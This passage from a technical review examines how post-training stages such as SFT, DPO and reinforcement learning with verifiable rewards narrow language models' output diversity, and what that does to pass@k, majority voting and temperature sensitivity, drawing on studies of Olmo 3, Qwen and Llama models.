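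The standard deviation of the score fell on all four tests. The published version of the paper (NAACL 2025) does not list two tests in this comparison, Arena-Hard and MixEval, among those where it fell. KTO and SimPO both lowered the MMLU score, so steadier scores were not always higher.

It is harder to say how much preference training contributes. Meta had already trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on human preferences, so the comparison is between a model with some preference training and the same model with more. Song and colleagues plot the results but don't tabulate the deviations after training, and they test significance only for the difference between greedy decoding and sampling.

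The starting deviations are also suspiciously high. As with the Qwen2 models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's deviation of 2.50 points on GSM8K is above the maximum for independent runs, about 1.3 points at its average score of 64.4%. On HumanEval, its deviation of 3.62 points is almost exactly the maximum for its average of 31.8%. Independent runs would vary that much only if the model had nearly the same chance of solving every problem. Something other than ordinary sampling probably added to the variation, and further training could have reduced that extra variation rather than the variation from sampling. The experiment is decent evidence that scores can become steadier after DPO, but weak evidence about how much.

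### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which follows Olmo 3 7B through its training. The Allen Institute for AI released versions of this model from each stage, in three training lines that start from the same base model.

The Think line writes out long reasoning before it answers. It was trained with SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and then with a variant of GRPO that used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three kinds of training, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of OpenAI models. The third line, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly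 from the base model, without SFT or DPO, and has six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, on 15 tasks that ranged from school mathematics to short stories. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring anything, so the results describe only the text a user would read as the answer. Their main measure was again the average distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the tasks:

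| | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The finished models from both full pipelines have roughly a third of the base model's semantic variety. Another measure, the Vendi score, converts the embeddings into an effective number of different responses, from 1 if all 16 are identical to 16 if they are entirely unrelated. It falls from 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. On GSM8K, the finished Think model scores 1.3, so its 16 answers have nearly the same meaning.

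The −38 for Instruct reflects two rounds of SFT, because its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT model, which had already lost 62 points, rather than from the base model. The second round raised variety by 24 points, from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this increase to the broader data, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. As variety recovered, accuracy fell from 92% to 73% on GSM8K and from 50% to 26% on a set of geometry problems.

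DPO lowered variety by an average of 23 points in Instruct and only 4 in Think. Part of this gap arises because Think had little variety left before DPO, but DPO also removed a larger share of what remained in Instruct (more than a third, compared with about a tenth in Think). The effect varied widely between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered variety by 53 points on summarizing news articles and 63 on predicting a program's output, but raised it by 21 on GSM8K.

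Reinforcement learning then lowered Instruct's variety by 37 points on GSM8K, far more than its average drop of 5. In the Think line, it raised variety slightly on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning can bring back kinds of answers that SFT and DPO had suppressed. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Instruct line used the same kind of reinforcement learning and lost variety. Their other suggestion, that Think's variety was already so low it could hardly fall further, fits both lines better.

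The 93% for RL-Zero is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety than it appears, because these models had also changed much less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A model that still makes most of its old mistakes would not be expected to become much more consistent. An RL-Zero model trained for longer on code is a better test. It solved about two-thirds of HumanEval problems, compared with less than a fifth for the base model, and its responses on that test were still slightly more varied in meaning than the base model's.

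The type of reward also seemed to matter. The version rewarded for following checkable instructions, such as a required format, kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and the shorter-trained version rewarded for working code kept 88%. However, the 99% average includes one task, program output prediction, where variety doubled. The average across the other 14 tasks is closer to 93%.

Sampling temperature does not explain the main result. The base model's outputs were somewhat more varied at its developers' recommended settings, a temperature of 1 with a tighter top-p, than at the temperature of 0.6 used in the matched comparison, so that comparison slightly understates the gap. Some test questions overlapped with the training data, most of all on HumanEval, but Karouzos and colleagues found the same patterns on tasks with almost no overlap.

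### Fewer mistakes or fewer kinds of correct answer?

A model can become more consistent by making fewer mistakes, which tend to differ from one another, or by giving the same correct answer in fewer ways. Most users would welcome fewer mistakes. The loss of variety among correct answers matters to someone who wants several independent solutions, but hardly at all to someone who wants one.

To separate the two, Karouzos and colleagues marked each of the 16 responses as right or wrong on six tasks with checkable answers. They then measured the average distance between all responses, and again between the correct ones only. On GSM8K, the distance between all responses fell by 0.094 from the base model to the finished Instruct model. Between correct responses it fell by 0.061, which is 65% of the overall drop. Roughly two-thirds of the lost variety therefore reflects correct answers becoming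 more alike, and the rest comes from errors disappearing. Applying the same division to their figures for the other tasks gives:

| Task | All responses: base → Instruct | Correct responses: base → Instruct | Share due to correct answers narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
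| IFEval (following format rules) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for mathematics, 57% to 64%. They describe 38% of the loss on MBPP as genuine narrowing, but their figures imply about 62%, so they may have swapped the two parts in the text.

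The loss of variety was most clearly harmless on HumanEval. The base model's programs varied greatly, mostly because so many of them failed, and its few correct programs were already fairly similar. The loss was least harmless on IFEval. A text can usually satisfy a format rule whatever its subject, so correct responses can differ widely, but the trained models lost most of that variety.

These shares are approximate because the correct-only averages for the base and trained models cover somewhat different questions. A question counts towards a model's average only if at least two of its 16 responses were correct, which happens mostly on easier problems for the base model but also on harder ones for the trained model. If easy problems have fewer sensible solutions, the comparison understates how much the variety of correct answers fell after training.

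The loss of variety shows up when many answers are combined. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score from 56% to 80%, because its errors were scattered while its correct answers agreed. The same vote added only 0.4 points to the finished Think model's score. The base model produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 95% of the problems, about as many as the trained models did. So on this test, training mostly made the model reliably give answers it could already reach some of the time.

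### More varied words, more similar meanings

The finished Olmo 3 models produced outputs that were more varied in wording but less varied in meaning than the base model's. Averaged over the 15 tasks, lexical variety, measured by distinct word sequences, rose from 0.42 in the base model to 0.58 in both finished models, while semantic variety fell by almost two-thirds. The two measures diverged most in story writing, where lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model and semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained models use varied vocabulary to express much the same content.

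That is probably true, but the way the lexical measure works may account for some of the rise. It pools all 16 responses and counts how many word sequences are distinct, relative to the number expected for that much text. A response that repeats itself therefore lowers the score, even if it has nothing in common with the other 15. Take single words and just two responses:

| Two responses | Distinct words | Same meaning? |
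|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat the cat sat" / "a dog ran a dog ran" | 6 of 12 | No |
| "the cat sat on a mat" / "one feline rested upon that rug" | 12 of 12 | Yes |

The lexical score doubles from the first pair to the second, while the meanings converge. Base models often get stuck repeating text at low temperatures, and fine-tuning largely prevents this. A rise from 0.23 to 0.80 could therefore come partly from stories that no longer repeat their own sentences, rather than from stories that differ more from one another.

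Even within Olmo 3, the pattern doesn't hold on GSM8K and algebra, where the finished models' wording became less varied along with the meaning. *I've Seen How This Goes* reports that both lexical and semantic variety fell in OLMo-2, measured on responses of matched length. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports almost the reverse of the Olmo 3 pattern. After SFT on human teachers' essay feedback, a model made more varied kinds of comment, but it used fewer distinct words than the teachers and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often.

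Two paragraphs about the same policy can have nearly identical embeddings and reach opposite conclusions. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its semantic variety, yet sentences from its different responses still contradicted each other slightly more than they supported each other. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of views or incoherence. The Instruct model lost just as much semantic variety, but its responses showed slightly more agreement than contradiction.

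### How much of the loss belongs to RLHF?

Many writers blame the loss of variety on RLHF. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on gwern.net, calls it a side effect of preference learning, and the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low output entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. Others disagreed early on. One commenter on the LessWrong post *rlhf does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* thought the base model davinci had the most varied outputs, followed by text-davinci-002, which OpenAI made with supervised fine-tuning, and then text-davinci-003, which it made with PPO. This was only an impression, but it suggests that both kinds of training reduced variety.

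The Olmo 3 figures allow a rough division of the loss of variety among training stages. In the Think line, SFT accounts for the entire net loss, because the later changes cancel out. In the Instruct line, the two rounds of SFT together account for 58% of the loss, DPO for 35% and reinforcement learning for 8%. Neither line used PPO with a reward model, the classic form of RLHF, so these shares do not apply to it. Kirk and colleagues measured that stage separately and found that, at least for summaries, PPO removed a lot of the variety that remained after SFT.

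SFT should narrow a model's outputs when the training examples are less varied than what the model already writes, and widen them when the examples are more varied. This is because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the training data. If 60% of the example responses say A and 40% say B, the ideal SFT model says A 60% of the time. If instead 60% of raters prefer A to B, an ideal preference-trained model with β = 0.1 that started from an even split says A about 98% of the time.

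Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how alike repeated samples are by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. If 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% no, two random respondents agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always answers yes agrees with itself 100% of the time, so the ratio of model agreement to human agreement is 1.9. They fine-tuned four small instruction-trained models on real answers from three large surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, all four ended close to 1, meaning their responses matched about as often as people's do.

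Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test on human solutions to programming problems, comparing the structure of the programs instead of looking for exact matches. The models started both above and below the human level, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and SFT moved the ratios towards 1. They also prove that the model's chance of a match differs from the data's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the data to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most ten percentage points. The bound holds for any model, but it is only informative when the divergence is small. A model fine-tuned on too little data can still end up too repetitive or too varied.

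Training on human-written examples does not always make a model's outputs much more varied. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, SFT on human-written teaching material increased the variety of teaching approaches only a little, except in essay feedback. DPO also helped little, even though every preference pair favored a human-written response over a model-written one.

The training data may explain why SFT reduced variety so much in the Think line. Two teacher models from related families wrote the examples, so a model that imitates them well is limited to their range of answers. The format seems to matter less. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, variety did not really recover on most tasks. They conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights rather than in reasoning before answering. Summarization is an exception that they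 do not discuss. On news articles, the finished model's semantic variety rose from 0.09 to 0.22 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.28, but a judge model preferred its summaries to the reference summaries only half as often as with reasoning.

Other studies differ on which training stage reduces variety most. Karouzos and colleagues cite work that found the steepest drop at DPO for stories, at the reward-based step for creative tasks and at SFT for reasoning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently, so the stage that appears responsible can depend on the measure. The order of training also matters, because the first stage to narrow the outputs leaves less variety for the next one to remove. To separate the effect of the algorithm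 from that of the data, a study would need to start several methods from the same model and train them on the same responses. The Think and Instruct lines don't provide this comparison because they differ in their data, starting points and answer formats.

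## Does training on checkable answers make a model repeat its answers?

Training on checkable answers mostly does make a model repeat its answers, at least the final ones. Some trained models settle on one answer and still vary their explanations, much as the ideal model would. But trained models also repeat themselves more on questions they get wrong, which matters to anyone who samples several replies and keeps one that works or takes a vote among them.

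### Answer entropy on easy and hard questions

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled 256 replies per question from two small Qwen2.5 base models, then again after reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, without SFT in between. The 3B model was trained with GRPO and the 1.5B model with Dr. GRPO, a variant meant to remove GRPO's biases towards certain response lengths and question difficulties.

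Average answer entropy fell for both models at every difficulty level, including on questions that the base model had solved in few or none of its 256 attempts. The 3B result is easier to attribute to training, because the prompt format for the 1.5B model also changed after training.

On the hardest questions, more agreement mostly meant agreement on a wrong answer. Among the training problems that the 1.5B base model never solved, the success rate rose by only half a percentage point. As the model dropped some wrong answers, almost all of their probability must therefore have moved to other wrong answers. GRPO doesn't directly reward this shift, because a group of eight wrong replies gives no training signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that it comes from easier questions, whose updates change weights that the model also uses for hard ones. Ten identical replies to a hard question are weaker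 evidence of a correct answer than they appear to be.

Kim and colleagues also argue that training sacrifices hard questions for easier ones, but the gains are clearer than the losses. The 1.5B base model solved 78 test questions between 65 and 128 times in 256 attempts, and after training it solved 65 of them more than half the time. Of the 18 questions that the base model solved one to four times, three dropped to zero after training, 11 stayed in the same range and four rose. But a question with a true success rate of 1 in 256 goes unsolved in 37% of sets of 256 attempts. If the 18 questions were spread evenly between one and four successes, two or three would drop to zero when the base model was sampled again, without any training.

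### Less certain tokens, more certain answers

Token entropy can rise while answer entropy falls. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured both in five trained models and the models they were trained from, using 32 replies per question on five mathematics tests. Their figures are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Trained model | Starting point | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
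|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | Distilled model | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | Distilled model | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Distilled model | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | Distilled model | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | Base model | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

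The distilled models had already gone through SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so their four rows cover only the reinforcement learning that followed. The DAPO-32B row covers all training after the base model. Answer entropy fell in all five models on every test, but token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B. Both recipes loosen PPO's upper limit on rare tokens, which may explain the rise in token entropy.

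The two measures can move in opposite directions because many different texts lead to the same answer. The entropy of complete replies equals the entropy of the answers plus the average entropy of the text among replies that share an answer. Training can raise the second term while it lowers the first.

One way to solve the karate problem is to divide $60 by $10, which shows that the boy must attend six classes, and then subtract six from ten. Another is to set up an equation for the number of classes missed. If a model uses the first method 90% of the time and the second 10%, and gives the answer 4 in 60% of its replies and 9 in the other 40%, the entropy is 0.47 bits for the method and 0.97 bits for the answer. If training then makes the methods equally common and 95% of replies correct, the entropy of the method rises to 1 bit and that of the answer falls to 0.29 bits. Comparing only the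 text of the replies would therefore make the model look less stable after training, even though its answers vary less.

Lower token entropy also doesn't mean that a model's answers agree more. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-7B started from the same model, and Skywork has the lower token entropy but the higher answer entropy on all five tests.

Part of ProRL's drop in answer entropy may reflect fewer unfinished replies, because Wu and colleagues counted all unfinished replies to a question as one shared answer. If 24 of 32 replies give the right answer and eight run out of space, the answer entropy is 0.56 nats. If training makes all 32 finish correctly, the entropy falls to zero, even though all the finished replies gave the same answer before training. ProRL's replies shortened from an average of 10,422 tokens to 6,479, so fewer may have run out of space. This explanation is less likely for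 DAPO-32B, whose replies grew from 1,426 tokens to 4,989.

Length also matters for token entropy, which is an average per token. Multiplying it by the average reply length gives a rough total for the whole reply. By this estimate, total entropy fell by about a quarter for ProRL and grew more than fivefold for DAPO-32B. DAPO-32B is therefore the better example of varied reasoning that leads to a uniform answer.

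### Why the base model wins with enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per question. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

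The mathematics comparisons are between base models and the same models after reinforcement learning. For programming and for problems that include images, the starting models already had some fine-tuning, and the same crossover appeared.

A model's success rates on individual questions explain the pattern. After training, Qwen2.5-7B had more Minerva questions with success rates near 100%, fewer with low rates such as 10% or 20%, and more at zero. Kim and colleagues illustrate the effect of such polarization with three questions. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of them half the time:

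| | Polarized model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 90%, 90%, 0.3% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| pass@1 | 60% | 50% |
| pass@2 | 66% | 75% |
| pass@256 | 85% | ~100% |
| pass^2 | 54% | 25% |
| Average run-to-run variance, p(1 − p) | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The polarized model is more likely to succeed in one attempt, but less likely to succeed at least once in two or more. It is also much more likely to succeed twice in a row, and its score varies less between runs. More generally, moving two questions' success rates further apart while keeping their average the same lowers run-to-run variance and, for any k above one, lowers pass@k and raises pass^k. The polarization that makes the trained model more stable therefore also explains part of the base model's advantage over many attempts.

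With rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal model under the KL-penalized objective would turn a success rate of 1% into 99.6% at β = 0.1, so the objective doesn't explain why success on some questions falls to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k can't fall under this ideal update. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to the small number of samples instead. Few groups of eight samples contain a solution that the model finds only 1% of the time, so the model may drift away from it before training has reinforced it. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and, as this explanation predicts, found losses on questions that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but could still solve within 256 attempts.

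The choice of algorithm seems to matter little here. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, GRPO and four related methods, using the same data and no KL penalty. On held-out questions from the same source, the gap between each trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points. Adding a small KL penalty to GRPO left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although a pull towards the base model should raise it. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's did not close the gap.

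### Has the model really lost anything?

One objection is that a base model's rare successes may be lucky guesses. On AIME, an American school competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 23% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 256 attempts, and would almost always do so in 8,192. A model whose wrong answers are more varied is correct by luck more often. Wu and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and that training looks more beneficial by this measure.

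Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest questions that each model solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one soundly reasoned solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. These samples are small, but the results on programming tests support the same conclusion, and a guess hardly ever passes every unit test.

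Another reply is that most training runs stop too early. According to Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, the developers of ProRL made this case with a much longer run. Yao and colleagues add a possible mechanism, in which training at first mostly strengthens options that are already common. Once the most common option is close to its maximum probability, its updates shrink, and a rare option with a higher reward can start to gain on it. But if both options always lead to a correct answer, their rewards are equal and this second stage never begins.

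Wu and colleagues' tests of ProRL partly support the reply. On a puzzle about coloring a graph with 20 points, ProRL succeeded on the first attempt 88% of the time. Its starting model never succeeded on the first attempt and needed 4,096 attempts to reach 90%. Overall, though, a later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model had missed and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved, with at least 1,024 attempts per question. Resampling noise would make gains and losses about equal, so the imbalance is good evidence of lost coverage. The earlier version also lost more than it gained on a set of programming problems, with 21 lost and 10 gained.

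In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept the crossover and its explanation, but argue that training can still create new abilities. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the problem 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. They trained models with GRPO on single steps of invented algebra systems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The success rate on whole problems matched the product of the success rates on the individual steps fairly closely, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

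The rise in success rate from 0.24% to 17% has been described as a move from incapable to capable. However, a model with a 0.24% success rate still has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Much of the disagreement is about what success rate counts as capable. Under either definition, someone who reads only one reply is more likely to get a correct answer after the rise.

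Training a model to imitate a stronger one can raise both its accuracy on a single attempt and its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Kim and colleagues compared a 1.5B base model with a version distilled from 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 56.7% for the base model and 70.0% for the distilled one. They then distilled another copy using only problems that the base model could already solve, and its lead over the base model disappeared as the number of attempts grew. They conclude that the gain over many attempts comes from new knowledge rather than from imitation itself.

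Wu and colleagues compared the methods more closely by training one base model on the same dataset with both SFT and DAPO's version of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved more, 66.9% compared with 55.2%. The base model solved 63.2% with 256 attempts, so only the DAPO model solved fewer problems than the base model at that number of attempts.

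### When the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting, or taking the most common answer, corrects scattered errors, as it did for Olmo 3's base model. It can't correct an error that most replies share. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, tested what GRPO does to such votes. They started from four instruction-tuned models, so the comparison covers only the added GRPO stage and not the whole path from a base model. They trained on 2,000 MATH problems with no KL penalty, and then took 160 replies per question at temperature 1 on five tests of mathematics and logic. The averages over three training runs were:

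| Model | Change in single-reply accuracy | Vote before GRPO | Vote after GRPO (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% (1.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% (5.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% (1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% (3.2) |

All four models became more accurate on single replies, but voting became less accurate for three of them. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each. The right answer wins a vote among 160 replies almost every time. If training leaves the right answer at 40% and a single wrong answer at 60%, single-reply accuracy rises by ten points, but the right answer wins the vote less than 1% of the time.

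Williams and colleagues attribute the decline to correlated errors. Replies to the same question are drawn independently, so the correlation comes from some questions being harder for the model than others. The correlation between single replies equals the variance of the success rates across questions divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success rate. This makes it another measure of polarization. It is zero if every question has the same success rate and one if the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest. On Llama, the correlation rose from 0.28 early in training to 0.46 at the end. The vote's accuracy peaked at 58.5% a quarter of the way through training, then fell by seven points.

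Polarization harms a vote only on questions where a wrong answer has become the most common one. Questions that the model now always gets right also add to the correlation, but they don't harm the vote. The harm becomes clearer with more replies, because the vote settles on whichever answer is most common. Averaged over the four models, with 16 replies the vote after GRPO scored about the same as the starting models' vote, but with 160 it scored 2.6 points lower.

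The evidence suggests a decline but doesn't establish one, because each model had only three training runs and the largest drop, 4.8 points, is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on MATH test problems, where the accuracy of a vote over 256 answers rose from 72.0% to 80.8% for their 1.5B model and from 76.5% to 79.5% for their 3B model. They started from base models, which had more scattered errors to remove, and tested only the kind of problem used in training. Williams and colleagues included number and logic puzzles that differ from their training problems.

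Even in Kim and colleagues' results, voting helped less after training. For the 1.5B model, voting across several replies beat a single reply by 11.4 points before training and 6.6 points after. The trained model's replies agreed more often, so each extra reply added less information.

### Consistency when the question is reworded

A model that repeats its answer to one prompt may still fail when someone rewords the question. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, wrote three paraphrases of each of 100 competition problems and sampled 16 replies to each paraphrase. They counted a problem as consistently solved if all three paraphrases received at least one correct reply:

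| | Base model | Li and colleagues' own SFT | Released final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 65% | 87% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 5% | 21% | 20% |

Qwen3's developers made the final 4B and 8B models by distillation, so the rise from 26% to 84% is not a result of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Each model first imitated responses from larger models, then wrote its own responses while training matched its token probabilities to those of the larger models. Only the final DeepSeekMath model was trained with GRPO.

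That model did no better than the SFT version in the middle column, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GRPO. DeepSeek applied GRPO to its own SFT model, whereas Li and colleagues trained their SFT version from the base model on different data. GRPO could have raised consistency from a lower starting point, or left it unchanged.

The measure is also lenient, because a model that solves each paraphrase only 20% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as consistent. The rise for Qwen3 shows that rewording makes fewer problems impossible for the model to solve. It doesn't show that the model gives the same answer every time on 84% of problems.

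Li and colleagues sampled 48 replies to each original problem. In Qwen3-4B, the share of replies giving the most common answer rose from 20% in the base model to 70% in the final model, and the average number of distinct answers fell from 26 to about two. In DeepSeekMath, the GRPO model gave about ten distinct answers and the separate SFT model gave 29, but the most common answer's share was almost the same, at 10.5% and 11.4%.

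Li and colleagues interpret this as a narrower range of answers without more agreement on any one of them. But if all 48 replies contained an answer, an average of ten distinct answers would put the most common one at about 10% or higher. A share of 10.5% would require an almost perfectly even split on nearly every problem. More likely, the software could not extract an answer from many of the replies, which would lower the share however well the remaining replies agreed.

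## Are trained models less sensitive to temperature and other decoding settings?

The average scores of trained models mostly change less than those of their starting models as temperature varies from 0 to a little above 1. The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from small models trained with GRPO on mathematics. Most studies of DPO and PPO compare finished models with base models, so much of the effect could come from SFT.

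### What temperature does to lopsided odds

Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two tokens to the power 1/T. At temperature 2, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the likelier token's probability falls from 90% to 75%. Odds of 10,000 to 1 become 100 to 1, and the likelier token's probability falls from 99.99% to 99%. Temperature therefore has less effect if training has concentrated the probability on one token.

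The number of rivals matters too. A vocabulary can hold 100,000 tokens or more, and a high temperature raises all the improbable ones at once. The table gives the favourite's probability in three cases:

| Rivals at temperature 1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival with 10% | 97.5% | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| One rival with 0.01% | ~100% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 100,000 rivals sharing 0.01% equally | ~100% | 99.99% | 91% | 24% |

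The last two rows are the same at temperature 1 but far apart at 2. So a model can seem insensitive to temperature across the range a study tests and still break down just above it. Some models break down at lower temperatures than others. Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, six of the 13 models in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) lost 17 to 38 points on a knowledge test, while the other seven lost at most 10.

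Truncation also has less effect when probability is concentrated. With top-p at 0.9, any token that holds at least 90% of the probability is the only one left to sample. In the Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model that Park and colleagues trained, this setting would leave more than one token to sample from at 22% of positions before reinforcement learning and 8% after it. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Its most likely token typically has over 90% of the probability, and its top two together have over 99%.

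Raising the temperature can change a long reply even when one token is far more likely than the alternatives at every step. If the odds in favour of that token are always 10,000 to 1 at temperature 1, a 200-token reply has a 98% chance of containing only the most likely tokens. At temperature 2, that chance falls to 14%.

### Counting the plausible next tokens

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure concentration with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. If H is the total entropy of a reply in nats and N is its length in tokens, the branching factor is

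B = exp(H / N)

A branching factor of 1 means the model has no real choice, and a branching factor of 2 means it has as much choice as a coin flip at every token. A single choice with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has a branching factor of about 2.5.

The name comes from picturing all possible replies as a tree that splits at each token. If every branch split B ways, the tree would have B^N replies after N tokens. A branching factor of 1.2 would thus allow about 80 million equally likely replies of 100 tokens. Whole replies can therefore differ even when the branching factor is low and each next token is predictable.

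Yang and colleagues sampled 50 replies per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, mainly from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The tasks included answering exam questions, writing news and stories, and continuing strings of random tokens. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the fine-tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where the branching factor could be as high as 12 for a base model, compared with 1.2 for a fine-tuned one.

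The branching factor usually fell as a reply went on, in both base and fine-tuned models. When the opening of a reply was replaced with random tokens and the model continued from there, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. The decline within a reply therefore seems to come mostly from the model conditioning on its own text. Fine-tuning lowers the overall level and makes the early decline steeper.

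They suspect that fine-tuning works largely by steering a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model's probabilities are already concentrated. In one test, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each reply, but a small fine-tuned model supplied a word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. The branching factor dropped quickly, and most of the supplied words came early. This fits their explanation, although some of the drop may come from the test's design, because the small model takes over where the base model's probabilities are most spread out.

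They also measured each training stage separately on story writing. In one public set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17, so SFT accounts for about 90% of the total drop. In the 7B version of OLMo 2, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13B version, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT.

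A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest responses reduced the branching factor less than ordinary DPO did. Yang and colleagues suggest that fresh responses expose the model to more of the possible solutions, and they describe ordinary DPO and PPO as offline methods. But PPO also trains on fresh responses, so their explanation doesn't show why PPO reduced the branching factor as much as ordinary DPO did.

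The branching factor is also of little use for judging what happens at very high temperatures, because it is calculated with top-p at 0.9, which excludes the improbable tokens that cause the collapse shown in the last row of the table above. Like token entropy, it doesn't measure whether the choice of token changes the answer.

### Do the scores hold steady?

Yang and colleagues tested the link to decoding on 200 multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics from the MMLU benchmark. They ran each model 64 times at every combination of two temperatures, 0.6 and 1, and two top-p values, 0.9 and 1 (which turns truncation off). The models reasoned before answering. Average accuracy was:

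| Model | T = 0.6, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.6, top-p 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 1, top-p 1 | Largest relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
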